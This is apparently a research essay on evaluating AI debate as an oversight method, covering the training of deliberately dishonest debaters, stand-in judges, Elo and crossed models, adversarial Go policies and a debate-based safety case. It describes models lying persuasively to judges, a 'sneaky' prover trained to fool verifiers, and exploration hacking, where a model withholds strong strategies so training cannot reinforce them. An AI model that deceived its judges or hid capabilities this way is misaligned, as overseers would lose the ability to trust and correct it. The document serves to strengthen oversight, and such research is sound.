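Newer models may have fewer of these problems. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy after a consultancy was close to chance, so Claude Opus 4.5 must have persuaded them of false statements about as often as true ones. In the New York University experiment, GPT-4 was 61 percentage points more persuasive when it told the truth. The two tasks were very different, and Carro's groups were so small that a gap of perhaps twenty points could have gone undetected. Even so, prompting alone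 may now be enough to make a model lie competently, at least when the judges are laypeople and the model has no opponent.

### Strengthening the dishonest side

The cheapest remedy is to count the debates in which the liar didn't really lie. Let f be the share in which the dishonest debater refuses or concedes, and let a be judge accuracy in the rest. If the judge is always right after a concession, measured accuracy is

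$$f + (1 - f)a$$

With f at 20% and a at 60%, the experimenter would measure 68%. Readers need both figures. Discarding the concessions isn't safe, because the model may concede where the lie is hardest to defend, and the remaining questions would then favour the liar. It is better to ask the model again. A model that refuses at random half the time will refuse eight times in a row on only about one question in 256, so a higher share of such questions suggests that the model refuses some questions systematically.

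If refusals are common, the experimenter can first train the model to imitate debaters who argued for false answers, as Arnesen and colleagues did. This teaches the model to accept the role, but it will argue only about as well as the people or models it imitates, and making it argue better requires optimisation.

One option is to optimise only the debater arguing for the false answer. With best-of-N, the honest debater might choose from four arguments while the liar chooses from sixteen, then sixty-four. If judge accuracy keeps falling, the first accuracy figure was too high. The liar may be winning only because the honest debater hasn't looked hard enough for a reply, so the honest debater should then have the same chance to improve.

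Arcadia Alignment's method makes such tests easier, because it can calculate the result of different amounts of selection from one pool of arguments. If the pool contains K arguments, ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-N selects the one with rank r is

$$\left(\frac{r}{K}\right)^N - \left(\frac{r - 1}{K}\right)^N$$

In a pool of 50, the best argument has an 18% chance of being selected when N is 10 and a 33% chance when N is 20. Researchers can therefore use the same pool to estimate the effect of one side trying harder, although the estimates become noisier as they depend on fewer arguments.

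It isn't clear how much optimising the critic helps. Arcadia Alignment found no clear difference in the solver's accuracy between an optimised critic and one that was only prompted, but its main experiments covered just 28 questions. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs suggest that training the critic matters, since solvers that faced a fixed critic did no better than those that faced none. Both findings could be right, because a fixed critic may cope with a solver that picks the best of twenty solutions, but not with one that has had many rounds of training in which to find the critic's blind spots.

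The most demanding option is to train a deceptive role with its own reward. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). On school mathematics problems, they rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They also repeatedly retrained the verifier, which became harder to fool. Drifting back to the truth, as Kenton and colleagues' solver did, earns the sneaky prover no reward, but the experimenter needs to know the correct answers during training.

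Training a separate model to lie would also stop honest and dishonest practice from interfering with each other. Kenton and colleagues raise this possibility about their shared solver and critic, and note that separate models would double the memory needed. Before training a second model, an experimenter can count refusals and try stronger selection on the false side. If judge accuracy is still falling at the largest N the experimenter can run, a separate liar is probably worth training.

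### Stand-in judges

Each round of Arnesen and colleagues' training needed about 10,000 verdicts. At half an hour per verdict, human judges would have spent 5,000 hours on one round. Experimenters who want to test human judges therefore usually train the debaters with a model as the stand-in judge and bring people in later.

If Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge being tested, a solver that poses as the judge has found a real weakness, which is what the inner step is meant to do. But the same trick is an artefact of training when the test is of human judges, because few people would mistake a line in the solution for their own verdict. Perfecting the trick doesn't help the solver find lies that people would believe, so the human judges will seem more accurate than they are.

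Arnesen and colleagues checked whether their debaters had learned tricks that worked only on the judge they trained against. They had a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, decide the same kinds of contest and compared the win rates. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to persuade one particular judge, while having an opponent may have discouraged the debaters from doing so.

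A high correlation shows that both judges rank the saved versions in a similar order, but not that they are equally easy to persuade. Suppose training raises a debater's win rate from 30% to 50% to 70% with the stand-in, and from 45% to 50% to 55% with the other judge. The correlation is 1, even though the debater gains 40 percentage points with the stand-in and only 10 with the other judge. The 0.98 figure also combines honest and dishonest debating, so honest arguments might carry over to the other judge better than lies do. Both judges were OpenAI models, which probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

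Debate can affect different kinds of judges very differently. Carro and colleagues used the same debater with all their judges, and debate raised human accuracy by about 16 points but lowered the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debater trained to lie to Gemma would win easily, so the training would do little to improve it.

Kirchner and colleagues found more encouraging results for anyone who has to use a model in place of human judges. They asked people to check the provers' solutions under time pressure. As training against the model verifier continued, people became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, so at least some of what fooled the model also fooled them. School mathematics may be a favourable case, since anyone in a hurry can easily miss a well-hidden arithmetic slip.

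Training the stand-in on the real judge's verdicts should make the two agree more often, which is one reason Arnesen and colleagues used human verdicts. But those verdicts came from older debates, and debaters in training will invent arguments that nobody has judged. The experimenter can collect human verdicts on some of the new debates, retrain the stand-in on them and continue training the debaters, much as Kirchner and colleagues kept retraining their verifier on new solutions.

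The last round of selection should use the judge under test, even if earlier rounds could not. For example, a stand-in judge could reduce fifty candidate lies on each question to four, and ten people could then read each of the four with the honest debater's reply. That takes 2,000 short readings for fifty questions. These readers should not judge the measured debates, because they will already have seen the liar's best arguments and the replies to them.

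## Checking that both sides are strong enough

Judge accuracy doesn't measure how skilled the debaters are. If the dishonest debater starts conceding, accuracy rises even though the debating has got worse. This happened in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where models often conceded when defending a false answer, even after being instructed not to. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. When the researchers gave the dishonest debater its own prompt with tips on deception, accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong.

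They advise experimenters to improve debaters by how often they win, and to ignore judge accuracy until the debaters are ready.

### Ratings overall and by side

A win rate is a fair measure of persuasiveness if each debater argues for both answers. Two debaters argue over a set of questions, then swap answers and argue again, and the experimenter averages the results. This way, both debaters argue for the correct answer equally often, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

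Khan and colleagues converted these averages into aggregate Elo ratings, choosing the numbers for which the Elo formula comes closest to the win rates of every pair that met. On questions with known answers, each debater can also have two separate ratings, Eᶜ for arguing the correct answer and Eᴵ for arguing the incorrect one. When debater 1 has the correct answer, it beats debater 2 with probability

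$$\omega_C = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2^I - E_1^C)/400}}$$

A debater's truth advantage is its Eᶜ minus its Eᴵ. In self-play both sides have the same pair of ratings, so the formula predicts judge accuracy from the truth advantage alone. A 200-point advantage corresponds to 76% accuracy.

Self-play accuracy therefore can't show which side has improved. In this invented example, two quite different changes produce the same accuracy.

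| | Rating when honest | Rating when dishonest | Self-play accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 100 | −50 | 70% |
| After, if both sides improve | 250 | 50 | 76% |
| After, if only the honest side improves | 150 | −50 | 76% |

A cross-play match between the old honest debater and the new liar shows whether the liar has improved. Judge accuracy would be 57% if it has and 70% if it hasn't.

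Ratings still depend on the judge. After swapping sides, every debater wins half its debates if the judge is always right, and also if the judge guesses. Equal ratings can therefore mean that the debaters are equally skilled or that the judge's verdicts don't depend on their skill. Khan and colleagues had several models judge the same transcripts. A GPT-3.5-Turbo debater won 18.1% of its debates against a GPT-4-Turbo debater when GPT-4-Turbo judged, and 30.4% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. These win rates correspond to Elo gaps of 262 and 144 points.

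Model judges' ratings also carried over poorly to human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters on human judges and got very similar results, even though one debater was rated 79 and the other −60. An experimenter should compare debaters under one judge at a time, and re-rate at least a few of them with the judge under test.

### Twenty debaters in a tournament

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four language models by varying the amount of best-of-N selection and critique. The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for three rounds over a question about it. GPT-4-Turbo judged from their arguments alone, with software marking which quotations really came from the story.

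The researchers rated the debaters in a Swiss-style tournament, in which each debater meets a new opponent with a similar record in every round. The four rounds took 40 matches, while testing every pair would have taken 190. Each match covered 291 questions, each debated twice with the debaters swapping answers, so the ratings come from about 23,000 debates. The researchers then measured judge accuracy on 400 other questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself.

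Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this truth advantage was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings. Judge accuracy in self-play also rose with aggregate rating. Self-play accuracy is another measure of the truth advantage, so this result confirms the ratings on new questions but is not a separate finding. Khan and colleagues called it "weak evidence" that debate between optimal players would produce the truth.

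Consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate as they became more persuasive, because selection improved their arguments for false answers more than their arguments for true ones.

The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 for the comparison with human judges. The table gives judge accuracy.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

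Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final test. Including trial runs and side experiments, the project collected 6,476 human judgements and took over a thousand hours of the judges' time. Debate beat consultancy both when judges could question the experts (p = .048) and when they only read a transcript (p = .001).

Khan and colleagues read all 161 debates in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, and some had more than one cause. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not properly answered its opponent. Inattentive judges contributed to 25%. The researchers concluded that the debaters were far from optimal and were limiting the judges' accuracy.

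Better honest debaters might well have raised accuracy above 88%. But like the New York University analysis, this one shows only what the honest side missed.

### Why the truth advantage might grow

Khan and colleagues' result is encouraging if truth is easier to argue than falsehood and this advantage grows as debaters improve, but much less so if their models were just bad at lying. The researchers acknowledge that training with human feedback had pushed their models towards honesty, and that debate may not work with deceptive models.

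The consultancy results are some evidence that the models could lie. The model judge's accuracy was 54%, which by the consultancy formula means that the consultant persuaded it of true answers only eight percentage points more often than of false ones. The model was therefore almost as persuasive to that judge when it lied as when it told the truth, until it faced an opponent. Human judges were 78% accurate, which implies a gap of 56 points, so weak lying could explain much more of the result with human judges than with the model judge.

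A lie that works without an opponent may work poorly in a debate. Khan and colleagues, like Radhakrishnan, selected arguments using a placeholder for the opponent's next argument. True arguments selected this way probably stand up better to a real reply than lies do, so the method may have increased the advantage of arguing for the truth.

The advantage may also come from the task. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and invented fewer. Judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues banned quotations, and more accurate when they allowed only quotations. The ratings partly measured skill at finding passages in a story, and a story usually contains more support for the true answer. Extra skill might help the liar just as much on a task with nothing to quote.

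Refutation seems to have mattered little. Both debaters wrote their first arguments at the same time, so neither could reply until the second round. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and adding more, up to six, did not improve their accuracy. If honest debaters had won mainly by exposing lies, accuracy should have risen once they could reply.

A model without honesty training would provide a more direct test. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* planned to repeat the experiment with an untuned version of Meta's Llama, but technical problems and lack of time prevented it. Fleming used GPT-4 Turbo instead, on 40 questions and without best-of-N. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates. In consultancy, the model persuaded the judge of 97.5% of the true answers and 67.5% of the false ones. Even without best-of-N, it could often persuade the judge of a false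 answer when it had no opponent, though 40 questions are too few to measure this precisely.

The Llama test should compare debaters with similar aggregate ratings. An untuned model may have a small truth advantage because it argues badly for both answers. If it matched a tuned model's aggregate rating but had a much smaller truth advantage, the tuned model's honesty training would probably explain the difference.

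### Putting more pressure on the liar

The easiest check is to increase N in best-of-N sampling for the liar alone. Plotting each side's rating against its own N shows whether either is still improving. If the liar gains 40 rating points each time N doubles while the honest debater gains five, the measured judge accuracy is probably too high.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won 50.4% of its debates against the same model with best-of-8, and 50.5% against best-of-32. The researchers sampled more randomly for best-of-32, and they suspect this may have hidden a further gain. Taken at face value, the figures show that choosing from more of the model's own arguments had stopped helping. There could still be better arguments that the model never writes, and selection can't supply those.

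Training can. The experimenter freezes the honest debater and trains a fresh opponent whose only reward comes from getting the judge to pick the false answer against it. The same can be done in reverse, with a frozen liar and a fresh honest debater. Let h and d be the honest and dishonest strategies that came out of self-play. Then W(j), the accuracy of judge j when both sides play as well as possible, must satisfy

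$$\min_{d'} V(j, h, d') \;\le\; W(j) \;\le\; \max_{h'} V(j, h', d)$$

Both limits hold because no particular debater can do better than the best one in the same role. The lower limit depends on how much an honest debater can guarantee, and the upper limit on how much damage a liar can do.

Suppose judge accuracy is 76% in self-play, the fresh liar lowers it to 60%, and the fresh honest debater raises it to 85%. If both searches were perfect, W would be between 60% and 85%, and the original 76% would be weak evidence about the judge. Limits of 74% and 78% would be far more reassuring. Real training may miss the best strategies, so the true limits may be further apart than the measured ones. A report should therefore state how much computing power each fresh debater received.

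A fall in accuracy to 60% may be due to a weak honest debater rather than a bad judge. If accuracy recovers once the honest debater has trained against the new lie, the cause was the honest debater's weakness.

People can look for lies that a model would not try. An experimenter could pay them for each lie that beats the frozen honest debater, then compare their success with the model's own on the same questions. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, which came close to this comparison, human liars persuaded judges 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%. If people's lies win more often, the model's lying is too weak to test the judge. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that the model lies well enough, because a few people with limited time will try far fewer lies than the model can try in training.

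### What self-play missed in Go

Flat ratings in self-play don't show that debaters have nothing left to learn. The board game Go provides a counterexample. KataGo, a program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained separate programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it.

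One adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against a version that played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule to block this and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

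The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Elo ratings can't describe these results, because a 97% win rate against KataGo would place the adversary about 600 points above it, while the losses would place the adversary below the amateurs, who are far weaker than KataGo. Measuring KataGo's strength against a pool of ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness.

The adversaries' training differed from KataGo's. They started from random play, which encouraged them to explore, and learned only from their own moves against the frozen copy of KataGo. They also used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They faced weaker versions of KataGo first, because a beginner that always loses learns slowly.

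Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Result against new adversaries |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions that show the known attack | The original adversary never won, but further training restored its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the defence's compute |
| Nine rounds of training the defender and the attacker in turn | A new adversary won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's compute |
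| A different type of neural network, trained by self-play | The ring attack still worked |

The nine-round defence is the most instructive for debate. With a modest amount of search, the final defender usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, so a researcher who had tested it only against those would have thought it safe. But a new adversary, which had never played the intermediate defenders, found another version of the same ring attack. The attack was less effective when the defender searched more deeply.

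Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself leaves mistakes undiscovered, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may never create the situations that would expose them. A debater that has practised lying only against a copy of itself could have the same problem.

The comparison with Go has limits. A Go adversary exploits its opponent, whereas a lying debater can exploit either the opponent or the judge. People can easily defend against the ring attack, and an honest person might just as easily answer a lie that defeats an honest model. Go also allows only a few hundred moves at each turn, while debaters can write almost anything, so self-play probably leaves even more of their options unexplored.

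An adversary's starting point also affected which attack it found. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary from an early version of the ring attacker, and it found an unrelated way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. Adversaries that started from finished ring attackers found more ring attacks. A debate experimenter should therefore train several new liars from different starting points.

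### What theory requires of each side

The 2018 debate game assumes that both sides play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, debate with cross-examination can settle every problem in the class NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Self-play gives the two sides equal ability, but it does not make them play perfectly.

Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, requires less of the honest debater, who only has to follow a step-by-step procedure for settling the question. The procedure must be of manageable length, and some steps may rely on human judgement. The liar may have far more computing power, and an experiment can approximate this by giving more of it only to the liar. If accuracy keeps falling as the liar's computing power grows, the honest debater may not have learned the strategy in the paper's proof, or the task may have no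 such procedure.

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, gives the debaters different jobs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes how a prover, Alice, breaks her case into smaller claims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. The rewards are meant to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. Bob should need at most a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice, but that factor can be very large in practice.

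The method also assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Where this assumption fails, the debate returns no answer, which is safe but not useful. Because Alice and Bob do different work, a single rating can't show that both are strong enough. An experimenter would have to train a fresh version of each against a frozen version of the other.

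### Showing that training has gone far enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They rely on debate training to make the system honest, so they need to show that the debaters have learned to debate well.

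Specifically, they claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by switching to any other policy. In a local equilibrium, a debater can't gain from small changes but might gain from a large one. The table lists the steps of their argument.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can be in global equilibrium | A mathematical proof |
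| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable |
| Training can find the global equilibrium in realistic time | Weak evidence from simpler games |
| The main thing that could prevent this is exploration hacking | None yet; the claim is "mostly a hunch" |
| The debaters are not exploration hacking | Exploration guarantees, which nobody yet knows how to provide |

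In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. A debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Its results would then level off just as they would if it had run out of better arguments, so diminishing returns alone can't show that a debater is arguing as well as it can.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get exploration guarantees. One is to estimate what the debater should achieve with more training by taking the best of many samples from a trusted model. A debater that falls short of this estimate may be holding back. Another way is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been avoiding better strategies.

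Training Bob against a frozen Alice is close to the fresh-opponent check, but Bob may also be holding back, especially if he and Alice started as the same model. An opponent built from a different model would make the test more convincing. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that exploration guarantees will also need new methods for examining how a model works internally.

They treat exploration hacking as the main danger, but admit they have no good evidence against the simpler possibility that training gets stuck before it reaches the global equilibrium. The Go results suggest that this possibility deserves at least as much attention. KataGo had no motive to hide good moves, but it still missed a weakness that amateurs can understand.

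The UK AI Security Institute, where the sketch's authors work, wrote in a post about the sketch that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques". It said that experiments still have to answer several questions, including whether debate training reliably reaches equilibrium.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that researchers have mostly presented safety cases for AI alignment as justifications for a finished system, whereas established safety-critical industries use them to reduce risks throughout a system's life. For debate, following that practice would mean attacking saved versions of both debaters during training, when developers can still change the rules or the training method in response to a successful lie, and continuing the attacks once the system is in use.

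## Measuring the judge once the debaters are ready

Once new opponents can no longer do much better than the debaters they replace, the experimenter can measure the judge. This is quick compared with training the debaters, but small choices about questions, order and comparison conditions can change the result as much as months of that training.

### The procedure

The experimenter first fixes the debaters' model, prompt and amount of best-of-N selection, and keeps them the same until the last verdict. Some weaker saved versions of the debaters should also take part, so that the judge faces several levels of skill.

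The questions must be new to both the debaters and the judge. A debater that has practised on a question may have memorised a lie that works on it, and a judge may already know the answer. Before reading any debate, the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges picked the right statement 85% to 93% of the time. The facts were probably in their training data, which left little room for a debate to improve their accuracy.

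The experimenter then randomises who argues which side and which answer comes first. Suppose a judge ignores the debate and picks the first answer a fifth of the time, and is right 75% of the time otherwise. This judge scores 80% if the true answer always comes first, 60% if it always comes second and 70% if the order is random. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that model judges often favoured one position, and did so more in debates than in other conditions. Running every question in both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, so a random order seems to be enough and needs half as many runs.

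Several judges should rule on the same transcripts, so that a difference between them can't come from one judge having seen better debates. Judges who ask questions during the debate change the transcript by doing so, so they can share only the debaters and the questions being debated.

The report should give judge accuracy, calibration and the dishonest side's win rate at each skill level. With one true and one false answer, the overall dishonest win rate is one minus accuracy, so it is more useful to list the rate for each liar and check which questions each one won. If four liars each win 20% of their debates, all on the same questions, the judge is vulnerable on 20% of questions. If no two of them win on the same question, the judge is vulnerable on 80%, and a debater trained to pick the best of the four lies would win far more often than any one of them.

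Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. Their Brier scores were 0.231 and 0.335, which means their stated confidence was slightly more accurate than always answering 50% after a debate, and much less accurate than that after a consultancy.

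Calibration matters most when the judge's confidence is the reward in training, as it was for Arnesen and colleagues. If confidence rises with the debaters' skill while accuracy stays level, training will reward persuasive lies more and more. Confidence can also indicate which verdicts to trust. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges were correct in 61.3% of all verdicts and 75.0% of those given with at least 85% confidence. These judges were still overconfident, and only 27.6% of their verdicts reached that level of confidence.

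### A crossed model

In a crossed experiment, every judge rules on debates between every honest debater and every dishonest one. A simple model of the results is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j + h_i - d_k + q_m$$

where p is the chance of a correct verdict. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that verdict. On the right, a is the ability of judge j, h is the skill of honest debater i, d is the skill of dishonest debater k, and q is how much question m favours the truth. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

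For example, if a is 0.5, h is 1.2, d is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the sum is 1.1, which means 75% accuracy. A liar who is 0.8 units better lowers accuracy to 57%, and a judge who is 0.5 units better then raises it to 69%. An experimenter who changed the liar and the judge at the same time would see only a six-point fall, and couldn't tell that the new liar had lowered accuracy by 18 points and the new judge had raised it by 12.

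Fitting the model requires cross-play, because self-play reveals only the difference h − d. Three honest and three dishonest debaters make nine pairings. With 60 questions and two judges, that gives 540 debates and 1,080 verdicts. An AI judge can judge all nine debates on a question if it keeps no memory of the others, but each human judge should see each question only once, because people remember earlier debates.

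Verdicts from the same judge or on the same question tend to be alike. Statisticians usually handle this with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which treats the judges or questions in the experiment as a sample from a larger population. Rahman and colleagues used such regressions to study how people's prior beliefs about COVID-19 influenced their verdicts.

### Debaters tuned to one judge

The crossed model assumes that a liar who is good against one judge is equally good against the others. That was false of the two imaginary judges in the first section. Fitting the model to those figures, with equal numbers of debates in each cell, gives this:

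| | Actual accuracy | Accuracy in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, padded argument | 55% | 71% |
| Judge A, forged quotation | 90% | 74% |
| Judge B, padded argument | 90% | 74% |
| Judge B, forged quotation | 60% | 76% |

Each judge has a serious weakness that doesn't show up in the model's estimates. In those estimates, the judges are about equally good, the liars are about equally good, and no judge's accuracy falls below 71%. The experimenter can correct the model by adding a term for each combination of judge and liar, which measures how much better that liar does against that judge than the other terms predict.

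The extra term doesn't help if every liar trained against the same judge. Suppose that judge, A, then scores ten points below judge B. A may be a worse judge, or the liars may have learned to exploit A's weaknesses but not B's. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so we can't distinguish them by collecting more data from these liars.

The remedy is to prepare one set of liars against judge A and another against judge B, and have both judges rule on both sets. Each judge's accuracy against its own liars is the better estimate of W, the accuracy when both sides argue as well as they can. Its accuracy against the other judge's liars shows how well lies prepared for one judge work on another. Honest debaters need to be prepared and tested in the same way, because an explanation that convinces A may not convince B.

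### When the judge changes

Changing a judge's training or instructions may also change which lies work best against it. Testing the changed judge against the old debaters can show whether the change stopped the old lies, but the experimenter has to repeat the inner step with the changed judge to find out whether it is harder to fool.

A small change in the wording of the judge's instructions can change how much debate appears to help. In one pairing of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points when the instructions encouraged scepticism, but by only 7.3 points when they were simpler. The gap narrowed because consultancy scores rose while debate scores hardly changed, apparently because the sceptical judge had been rejecting too many correct solutions. Nobody had trained the debaters against either set of instructions. With such training,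 the liars might have learned to sound modest to the sceptical judge and confident to the other.

Several researchers now suggest training judges, since models get far more practice at answering questions than at weighing two sides of an argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* proposes this as a way for debate to do better than the judge alone. Suppose such training raises a judge's accuracy from 70% to 80% against the existing debaters, but accuracy falls back to 73% once the debaters have trained against the new judge. Seven of the ten points gained would have come from testing the judge against dishonest debaters that hadn't trained against it. Similarly, the Go program that withstood every earlier attacker lost 81% of its games to a new one.

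Testing a new judge before the debaters have practiced with it can also underestimate its accuracy. Honest debaters may have learned to simplify their case for a judge who couldn't follow the full version, which a better judge might reward. Practicing with the new judge could therefore raise accuracy further. The experimenter should give both sides another round of preparation and publish the accuracy before and after it.

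### Equal effort for consultants

The measured gain from debate also depends on how much the consultant has been optimized to persuade. In an invented example with equal numbers of true and false answers, a consultant that has only been prompted persuades the judge of 85% of the true answers and 45% of the false ones, so the judge's accuracy is 70%. With best-of-N selection, the consultant persuades the judge of 90% and 70%, and accuracy falls to 60%. If the judge's accuracy in debates is 72%, debate is better by two points against the prompted consultant and by twelve against the optimized one. Comparing strong debaters with a weak consultant can therefore hide most of debate's advantage.

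It could also exaggerate the advantage, if selection mainly improved the consultant's honest arguments. The safe course is to give consultants the same model and number of samples as the debaters, and to train them the same way but in consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes best-of-4 selection for its debaters and mentions none for its consultants. This probably made little difference, because its judges were about as accurate when the debaters wrote a single draft.

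Two debaters also produce more text than one consultant. To check whether the extra text explained debate's advantage, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gave the judge two independent consultants on programming problems. Debate still did better, presumably because a second consultant defends a solution instead of examining it as a critic would.

A comparison with no arguments is just as important. If the debaters produce the answers themselves, the judge should also rule on those answers without the arguments. Otherwise, researchers may credit debate for help the judge got from seeing a stronger model's solution.

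### Results with prompted debaters

Several recent experiments gave debaters instructions but no other preparation. Their results show how judges cope with the arguments that current models produce by default.

A small replication in 2024 used grade-school mathematics problems. The experimenters generated 100 wrong answers with proofs to oppose the right ones, and had seven models debate them before four model judges. Debate did slightly better than consultancy but didn't consistently beat the judge working alone. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate.

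The persuasiveness ratings are hard to trust because judges tended to prefer debaters from their own model family. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with another copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Llama 2 7B with the larger Llama 2 13B. If a rating partly measures resemblance to the judge, we have little reason to expect accuracy to rise with it. The flat result may therefore reflect how the experimenters measured the debaters, and it is weak evidence of how the judges would do against a skilled liar.

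A 2026 test of limited fact-checking gives clearer evidence of debaters lying poorly. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of these countries but could ask another model that had read them whether particular claims were true. The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

| Questions the judge could ask | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
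|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

A few fact-checks made both judges worse. The smaller judge often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the liar, then trusted the liar because the claim was true. The larger judge more often checked a roughly correct claim by the honest debater, then trusted that debater less when the fact-checker answered no. In one case the judge asked whether a country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the fact-checker answered no.

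The 1.9% error rate is the most revealing figure, because a judge facing an equally convincing liar would have had to guess. The judge knew nothing about these countries and could check nothing, much as in Irving and Askell's example of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Either the wording of the answers or the liars themselves must have given the truth away.

A published transcript suggests that the liars contributed to the high accuracy. The honest debater said that a blockade had led one country to produce more iron than it had ever produced bronze, and had cost its rival 60% of its toll revenue. The liar accepted both facts, calling the first misleading and the second a temporary setback. A determined liar would have denied them or invented better ones. The high accuracy therefore mainly reflects how the debaters behaved, but the trouble with fact-checks comes from the judges. It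 might get worse with trained liars, who could learn to fill their arguments with true but irrelevant claims.

Judges can also fail when the debaters have done their job. In one debate from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a program worked for every input except zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code, and accepted the program with high confidence. In another debate, the critic gave a small input on which a program would fail, and a different judge traced it through and changed its verdict. Without the critic, that judge had tested only the problem's examples and a trivial case.

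These debates come from the May 2026 experiment with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The experiment measured judging by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

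*When does debate help a weak judge?* says that debate helped judges above "a capabilities threshold". The programming results fit this description, since the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems alone, while the two that didn't could solve 59% and 52%. But on ARC-AGI-2's logic puzzles, debate helped judges that could solve only 13% and 29%, so if there is a threshold, it isn't a fixed level of skill at the task.

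Checking what the critic says may be closer to the relevant skill. Reviewers read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and noted whether each judge had done its own checking. In debates with rebuttals, the judges that benefited from debate had done so in at least 91% of the sampled verdicts. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of its sampled verdicts in consultancies but 31% in debates, perhaps because it relied on the critic instead.

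The critics in the two unsuccessful pairings also had no advantage over the judges, so the result reflects both the judges and the debaters, and fixed pairings can't show which mattered more. A crossed experiment, which pairs every judge with every critic, could separate the two. If gpt-oss-20B still didn't check critiques from a much better critic, the judge would be the problem. Even then, the experiment would provide little evidence about lying, because the critics were free to agree with a correct solution and nobody had to defend a false answer.

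In their October 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues assigned false statements. Every judge faced the same debater, so the differences in results mostly reflect the judges and what they already knew. Debate made people and GPT-5.2 more accurate, but it did not significantly improve any other commercial model without an assigned belief, and it made all three small open models less accurate.

Going by the published percentages, 53 of 92 people chose the right statement after the debate, compared with 38 before it. The improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues say that their results concern average debates, not the worst ones a system could produce.

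### Results with some selection

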